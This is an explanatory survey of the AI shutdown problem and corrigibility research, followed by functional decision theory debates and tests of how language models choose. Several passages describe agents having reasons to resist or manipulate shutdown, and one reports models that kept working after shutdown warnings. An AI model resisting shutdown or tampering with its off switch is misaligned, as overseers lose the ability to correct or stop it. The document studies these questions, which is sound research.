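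Other work has weakened the result even for robots without bugs. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, argues that an agent might not value learning, or might not be certain to learn what people prefer. Garber, Subramani and colleagues, in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), show that an AI that shares a rational human's goal can still have reason to avoid shutdown if each can see things the other can't.

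### An agent that doesn't compare long lives with short ones

In *The Shutdown Problem* (2024), the philosopher Elliott Thornley proved three theorems that apply to a wider class of agents than expected utility maximisers. An agent that prefers the button to stay unpressed will try to prevent a press, and one that prefers a press will try to cause one. This assumes, among other things, that the agent thinks at least one step ahead and has no objection to tampering with the button in itself.

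His next theorem suggests that a useful agent will usually have such a preference. Suppose an agent can discover from 0 to 5 facts in either a short life or a long one, which gives 36 ways to pair a short life with a long one. Suppose also that it prefers more facts to fewer within each length, and that its preferences are complete, meaning that for any two options it either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. It can be indifferent in at most 6 of the 36 pairs. In at least 30, it prefers one length of life to the other, and so has a reason to prevent or cause a button press. According to the last theorem, the more an agent cares about the future, the more it will sacrifice now to control the button later.

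Thornley proposes giving up completeness. Someone may have no preference between a career in law and one in music, and still have none when the law firm adds £100 to the salary. If they had been exactly indifferent, the extra £100 would have made them prefer law. Thornley's *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025) proposes training agents to have preferences only between lives of the same length. The fact-finder would prefer 5 facts to 4 if both lives ended at noon, but would have no preference between any life ending at noon and any ending in the evening. Together with some other conditions, this implies that the agent never gives anything up to make its life longer or shorter.

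In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) developed a way to train agents to choose at random between shorter and longer lives. An agent's reward shrinks when it keeps choosing the same length. In later experiments by Cullen and colleagues (2026), agents moved around small grids collecting coins and could press a button to make the game last longer. They learned to choose at random between the game lengths and to collect nearly as many coins as possible within each.

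Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that such agents give up too much. In his example, a game lasts two steps, or five if the agent presses a button. The trained agent chooses the longer game only half the time, no matter how many coins the extra steps would bring. Pressing the button stands for resisting shutdown, so some of this loss comes with the safety that the method is meant to provide. But an agent may also have good reason to keep itself running, for example by recharging its battery to finish a job, and the training would have to allow that.

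Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson have proposed an agent whose final goal is to be shut down. This brings back the danger that the agent will do harm to make people press the shutdown button.

### Safety ahead of the task

In the 2026 workshop paper *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Aran Nayebi ranks safety above the task. The agent's utility has five parts, in descending order of weight: deferring to people, preserving their access to the off switch, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing the task. Nayebi limits the task reward and gives the other parts enough weight that no success at the task can make up for disobedience. In the off-switch game, for instance, the agent gains a point for waiting and loses one for acting without approval or switching itself off.

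Nayebi calls this the first complete formal solution to corrigibility in the off-switch game, and proves that in a single round the agent always waits for the human. The result for many rounds is much weaker, because Nayebi's definition of building an agent assumes that new agents inherit their maker's values, a property that utility indifference failed to produce.

The theorem also requires the safety margins to outweigh everything the agent could gain in later rounds. Given how the weights are ranked, this is possible only if the agent values each round at less than a ninth of the one before. Such an agent is very impatient, and Thornley's last theorem suggests that patient agents are the problem. Even for the impatient agent, the limit on the chance of failure is loose, because over ten rounds it multiplies any errors in the agent's learned values or planning by more than 400 million.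 Nayebi acknowledges that the framework is not a ready-made solution for current language models. Someone would still have to teach a model what counts as truthful or irreversible.

### Corrigibility as a trained disposition

Companies train a language model towards the behaviour they want rather than writing a utility function for it. People now often call a model corrigible if it has learned to accept oversight and correction, regardless of its internal workings. Carey and Everitt also define their version of corrigibility by behaviour. Their agent obeys requests to shut down, makes sure that people make those requests when they need to, and can always stop without leaving them worse off.

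In the constitution it published in January 2026, Anthropic asks its Claude models to give very high priority to not undermining human oversight. Claude may refuse a task or argue against a decision, but it should not lie, sabotage work or try to escape in order to avoid correction or shutdown. In the 2025 versions of its Model Spec, OpenAI tells its models not to pursue self-preservation or evade shutdown as ends in themselves.

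These documents describe the behaviour that training should produce, and the company can then test for it. Soares and colleagues wanted a proof that the agent's goal gives it no reason to resist, even in untested situations. Nayebi similarly objects that current training methods combine all of a model's norms into a single learned score, so nothing guarantees that obedience will take priority when it conflicts with the task. However, the 2015 proofs apply only to an agent that maximises a known utility function, and a trained model may not do that.

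An AI could prefer to carry on working and still prefer to stop once someone asks. Thorstad compares this to his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting off the pavement than leave it, but drops it when told to. Thornley's theorem excludes such an agent by assuming that it doesn't mind tampering with the shutdown button. Thornley accepts that developers might train an aversion to tampering, but doubts that they could be confident it was strong and general enough, since they cannot yet predict or explain what their systems do.

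Paul Christiano is more optimistic. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), he thinks training that rewards deference and penalises avoiding shutdown could make corrigibility stable, so that a roughly corrigible model would tend to correct its remaining errors. No result has settled whether he is right. In the experiments Thorstad reviews, some leading models kept working after a warning that they were about to be shut down, though clearer instructions removed nearly all of the resistance.

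## How should an agent choose when others can predict its choice?

The agent that built an arm to press its own shutdown button mistook good news about a coin for control over the coin. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) argue that one standard theory of choice makes this kind of mistake in general. They think the other standard theory makes the opposite mistake when somebody can predict the agent's choice, and they propose a third theory.

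### Newcomb's problem

The central example is a puzzle that the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only box B. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already filled the boxes and left. She put $1,000,000 in box B if she predicted that the agent would take only that box, and nothing if she predicted that the agent would take both.

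All three theories tell the agent to maximise expected utility. They differ in what the agent should suppose when it imagines each act.

- Under evidential decision theory (EDT), the agent chooses the act that would be the best news about the world. Taking one box would be 99% reliable evidence that the box is full, so it is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. Taking two is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. An EDT agent takes one box.
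- Under causal decision theory (CDT), the agent chooses the act that would cause the best results. Nothing it does now can change what is in box B, so it uses the same probability, p, of a full box for both acts. One box is worth p × $1,000,000, and two boxes are worth $1,000 more whatever p is. A CDT agent takes both, and usually leaves with $1,000.
- Under functional decision theory (FDT), the agent chooses as if fixing the output of its decision procedure everywhere that output matters. It matters in the predictor's forecast as well as in the agent's own hands. One box is therefore worth $990,000 and two are worth $11,000, and an FDT agent takes one.

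### Two calculators

FDT treats the prediction as depending on the choice, even though the prediction came first. To justify this, Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and the predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both working out 6288 + 1048. Neither calculator affects the other, but anyone who sees 7336 on one can be fairly sure the other shows it too. Yudkowsky and Soares call this subjunctive dependence, meaning that two systems behave alike because they compute the same function. If both calculators happen to be pink, their colors are only correlated, since giving one a green case would leave the other pink.

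In the smoking lesion problem, a lesion makes people love smoking and gives them cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. The lesion does not compute anyone's decision, so an FDT agent treats its own risk of cancer as fixed and smokes, as a CDT agent does. An EDT agent abstains because smoking would be evidence that it has the lesion.

The formal difference between CDT and FDT is small:

CDT: choose the a that maximises E[V | do(Act = a), Obs = x]

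FDT: choose the a that maximises E[V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a)]

Here V is utility, x is what the agent has observed, P is its probabilities, and G is a graph of what depends on what. The "do" operation sets one variable directly and updates only the variables that depend on it. A CDT agent sets its physical act, while an FDT agent sets the output of its decision function, on which both the act and the prediction depend.

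But someone has to supply the graph, and researchers have no methods for discovering subjunctive dependence comparable to those for discovering causes from observation and experiment. If a function outputs "one box" on some input, it does so by logical necessity. Asking what would follow if it had output "two boxes" means reasoning from a counterpossible, a supposition as impossible as 6288 + 1048 making 3159. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they have no satisfactory account of how to do this, and call the gap "the main drawback of FDT relative to CDT". They reply that people do reason this way in practice. For instance, mathematicians explore what would follow from an unproved conjecture, even if it later turns out to be contradictory.

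### Refusing to pay a blackmailer

FDT gives a different answer from both rival theories in the mechanical blackmail problem. A blackmailer has information that would cost her and the agent $1,000,000 each if it came out. She has written a program that will publish it unless the agent wires her $1,000 within 24 hours, and she can't stop the program once it is running. She therefore runs it only if she predicts that the agent will pay. The agent receives her blackmail letter.

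CDT and EDT agents both pay, because the program is already running and $1,000 is less than $1,000,000. An FDT agent instead chooses what its procedure outputs when a letter arrives, and the blackmailer worked out that output before she sent anything. If the output is "pay", she always sends the letter and the agent loses $1,000. If it is "refuse", she sends the letter only by mistake. With an error rate of 0.09%, refusing costs an average of 0.0009 × $1,000,000 = $900, so the agent refuses. It does the same for any error rate below 0.1%, even with the letter in its hand and the loss of a million now certain. (The paper gives 0.011% as a rate at which the agent would pay, which must be a slip for 0.11%.)

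Yudkowsky and Soares know this looks odd, and respond with a case where many people's intuitions favour FDT. A traveller is dying in the desert. A driver who detects lies with 99% accuracy offers a lift to town in return for $1,000 from a cash machine there. Once in town, a CDT or EDT agent has nothing to gain by paying. It knows this in advance, so it can't honestly promise to pay, and the driver leaves it to die. An FDT agent would pay once in town, so it can promise honestly and gets the lift. CDT and EDT agents would bind themselves beforehand to pay the driver and refuse the blackmailer if they could, while an FDT agent does both without binding itself.

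### The referee and the bomb

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz reviewed the paper for a philosophy journal and later published an edited version of his report as *On Functional Decision Theory*. He had recommended another round of major revisions, but the editors rejected the paper because it had already been through one round and still had serious problems. Schwarz thought it made a significant point, but he complained that it was unclear, neglected similar theories such as Justin Fisher's "Disposition-Based Decision Theory", and criticised CDT and EDT in ways that were "largely unoriginal, superficial, or mistaken". He denied that the authors' position outside academia had anything to do with the decision.

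Schwarz also thinks functional decision theory (FDT) is wrong. Suppose someone is blackmailing you over a secret that would ruin you. A single payment of $1 would keep it quiet, and you are certain that nobody will ever blackmail you again. The blackmailer predicts behavior very well but can make mistakes. An FDT agent refuses to pay, which Schwarz calls insane: "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table." He concedes that neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises.

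William MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) describes a case with higher stakes. You must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will burn you slowly to death. Right is empty but costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor, wrong once in a trillion trillion cases, put the bomb in Left only if she predicted that you would take Right, and she left a note saying that she predicted this. You are the last person in the universe, so nobody will ever learn what you choose. An FDT agent takes Left, because agents who do so almost never find a bomb there. By the same calculation as in the blackmail case, it would take Right only if burning to death were worse for it than losing $100 trillion trillion.

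MacAskill says this violates a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, under which an agent who is certain what each act will bring should choose the one that brings the most. The fullest reply came in the comments from Abram Demski, then a researcher at MIRI. He argued that, as the problem is described, the odds are a trillion trillion to one that an agent who takes Left will never see the bomb. Objecting once it has appeared is like a gambler calling an excellent bet irrational because it happened to lose. Another commenter pointed out that the answer also depends on what the predictor's simulation of you saw. If the simulation saw no bomb, its choice has no bearing on what you should do when you see one, and an FDT agent can take Right.

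### Scoring the act or the policy

These two disputes are about how to measure success. People who follow CDT do better among those who have already received the letter or seen the bomb, but people who follow FDT do better on average among everyone who might have faced the blackmailer or the predictor, because most FDT followers never get the letter or see the bomb. Schwarz accepts that FDT does better on average for purely selfish agents, but he thinks this is the wrong test. He would compare how well the theories do across many decision problems, regardless of how the agents came to face them.

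MacAskill distinguishes which act is right from which decision procedure an agent should use. A causal theorist can say that paying the blackmailer is the right act, but that it is right to be the sort of person known to refuse. Demski replies that CDT agents, given the chance, would replace their own theory with something like FDT before facing many of these problems, while FDT agents would keep theirs. This is a good reason to build an FDT agent if you expect it to face predictors, but it doesn't show that refusing is rational after the blackmail letter arrives unless you already accept that the best policy determines the best act.

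Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, had the theories compete in a simulated population and argued for adopting whichever earns the most. Schwarz suggests that evolution could produce similar behaviour by changing what agents want, and a designer could do the same. Like an FDT agent, a CDT agent refuses blackmailers if it is proud enough to prefer ruin to submission, and cooperates with its twin if it cares about the twin.

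Schwarz thinks FDT agents do worse than CDT agents in a case he calls Procreation. Having a child would make your life miserable, but you would still rather exist miserably than not exist. Your father probably faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended childlessness, you would probably never have been born, so FDT tells you to have the child. One reader replied that your grandfather must have reasoned the same way, as must his father, so the story needs an endless line of ancestors. Schwarz answered that he meant the link between father and child to be only probable, which removes this problem. Whether FDT does worse then depends on whom one counts. Living CDT followers are happier, but a family of them facing this choice would have died out.

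Yudkowsky and Soares grant that any decision theory does badly when someone punishes agents for following it. They claim only that FDT appears to do best on "fair" problems, where the outcome depends solely on the agent's behaviour in the dilemma at hand. Schwarz finds this circular. A causal theorist can say that Newcomb's problem is unfair, because the outcome also depends on what is in box B, which the agent can't control.

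Demski agreed that the paper had "dropped the ball" here. He proposed a precise standard, under which the best policy is the one with the highest expected utility according to the probabilities the agent held before it observed anything. MacAskill objected that someone who once expected to prefer avocado sandwiches, but has since found that they prefer hummus, would have to order avocado. Demski replied that "order whichever I turn out to like" is also a policy, and has higher expected utility than always ordering avocado. The reply works and makes the standard coherent, but the critics' objection in the Bomb case is to this same standard.

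### What would follow from an impossibility?

Other objections would stand even if everyone agreed on the scoring. In mathematics, anything follows from a false statement. If an FDT agent takes one box, then supposing that FDT outputs "two boxes" implies that box B is empty, that it is full, and, in Schwarz's example, that it contains a round square. Schwarz asks why the agent does not instead suppose that it is the kind of agent that takes two boxes, which is possible.

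Demski calls the difficulty grave. He thinks MIRI's work on logical induction is real progress, but so far it has produced something closer to EDT than to FDT. His main defence of FDT is that CDT has the same problem, since a deterministic machine also could not have acted differently. Schwarz had already rejected a similar argument. He says that when we ask what would happen if you took one box, we imagine your decision procedure outputting "one box", which is not contradictory.

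MacAskill doubts that there is a fact about which function a system computes. A foreign calculator might show a minus sign wherever ours shows none, and none where ours shows one. The two calculators compute the same function if the foreign sign means the opposite of ours, and different functions if it means the same. Nothing inside the machines determines which meaning is correct, so nothing determines whether a predictor ran *your* procedure. Demski replies that we need such facts anyway, for example to say which physical processes involve suffering. This reply shows why an account of these facts matters, but doesn't provide one.

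Many predictors do not run anyone's decision procedure. If Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two, a predictor could do better than chance by asking where you come from. FDT would then seem to recommend taking two boxes, although the case for taking one did not seem to depend on the predictor's method. Demski is willing to accept this recommendation for some predictors this crude.

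### Cheating Death in Damascus

*The Journal of Philosophy*, a leading journal, published the theory in May 2020 in *Cheating Death in Damascus* (2020), by Benjamin Levinstein and Soares. Its argument relies less on Newcomb's problem. In a version presented at a workshop, Soares and Levinstein (2017) say that intuitions about Newcomb's problem are too divided to support either side, so they look for cases where CDT and EDT fail more plainly.

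Against EDT, "Functional Decision Theory" describes a predictor who sends you a truthful letter. The letter says she sent it because exactly one of two things is true: either your house has no termites and you will pay her $1,000, or it has termites, which will cost you $1,000,000, and you will not pay. Paying would then prove that there are no termites, so an EDT agent pays. CDT and FDT agents refuse, because paying doesn't get rid of termites and only affects when such letters arrive.

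Against CDT, they use Death, who predicts perfectly where you will be tomorrow and goes there to meet you. You can stay in Damascus, flee to Aleppo or pay to climb Mount Olympus, where dying at least brings a conversation with the gods. The payoffs are:

| | Death is in Aleppo | Death is in Damascus | Death is on Olympus |
|---|---|---|---|
| You go to Aleppo | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| You stay in Damascus | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
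| You climb Olympus | −1 | −1 | 500 |

An agent's choice cannot cause Death to change his plans, and Olympus has the lowest payoff wherever Death plans to be, so a CDT agent never goes there. But Death is always where the agent goes, so the only payoffs that ever occur are 0 in either city and 500 on Olympus. EDT and FDT agents choose Olympus and get the 500. This is a stronger case than Newcomb's problem, because a CDT agent knows that it will die in either city and still refuses the better death. Soares and Levinstein leave the problem of counterpossibles open. They also leave open how similar two procedures must be before one depends on the other, which matters because most predictors have only a rough model of the agent.

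### The argument in 2026

Academic papers on Newcomb's problem now cite this work. They include *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) and *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026). The second paper notes that many decision theorists have strong opinions about which theory is best for the problem but don't state an objective measure of performance. It compares theories by the average utility they produce in an explicit model.

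The online argument also resumed in 2026, and much of it was about similarity. Critics asked what FDT implies for two successive versions of a language model, whose procedures are close but not identical. Basing the answer on how often their outputs agree would make FDT more like EDT and give it the same problem with the smoking lesion, and nobody has specified an alternative. A defender replied that two programs count as the same for this purpose when working out one's output helps you work out the other's, which makes MacAskill's two calculators the same. This test handles copies and translations well, but how it applies to near-copies remains unclear. Some defenders of FDT now suggest that it is really a theory of which commitments are worth making, which would mean both camps could be right about different questions.

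### How language models choose

Yudkowsky and Soares expected AI systems to face such problems often, because "computer programs are easier to copy than human brains" and often easier to predict. The usual test case is a prisoner's dilemma between similar agents. In the version used in *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL*, each player gets 1 point if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the cooperator loses 1. Defecting gains a point whatever the other player does, so a CDT agent defects. But suppose the other player makes the same choice as you with probability s, and otherwise defects. Cooperating has an expected score of s − (1 − s) = 2s − 1 and defecting has an expected score of 0, so cooperating is better when s is above 50%.

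In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) ran the best test so far. They gave nine language models a prisoner's dilemma and a score, from 0% to 100%, for how similar the other player was, and sampled each decision ten times. When the instructions did not mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o almost always defected. With the score, six models (versions of Gemini, Grok, DeepSeek, Kimi, Gemma and Qwen) always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every level, often reasoning, as a causal decision theorist would, that it had no control over the other player. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80% and never at higher scores.

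The models' written reasoning suggests that they cooperated because they expected it to benefit them. They treated their own payoff as important throughout and rarely mentioned the welfare of both players. But the test can't distinguish FDT from EDT, since both recommend cooperating with a close enough copy. The models also didn't always respond to real similarity. Gemini, Grok and Qwen sometimes cooperated when told only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable, and Gemini and Claude responded to scores that were random noise.

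A pair of classic puzzles separates the theories better. *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder* tested major models from early 2026 and found that they took one box in Newcomb's problem and smoked in the smoking lesion problem, which is FDT's combination of answers. But both puzzles are famous, so the models may have been repeating popular answers. Epoch AI charts results on a benchmark that measures models' ability separately from their attitudes. The benchmark scores models on 407 questions with agreed answers and leaves out questions on which the theories disagree. Guessing earns 40%.

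A model's attitude towards decision theories is hard to infer from a single answer. *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a commentary on Anthropic's documentation for that model, discusses a question about a programmer whose code will train an agent to follow CDT instead of EDT. Claude Opus 4.7 was asked four times whether an assistant must warn her, and it said no each time. That counts as the CDT answer, but it may only reflect a view about what assistants owe their users. Kundu and colleagues report that, across many questions, Anthropic found more capable models had attitudes more favourable to EDT.

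Training can also move a model towards CDT. Reinforcement learning on prisoner's dilemmas against its own copy made Kimi favour CDT more than before. One possible reason is that defecting scores one point more than cooperating, whatever the other copy does, so training that rewards each choice separately would favour defecting even when both copies end up with nothing.
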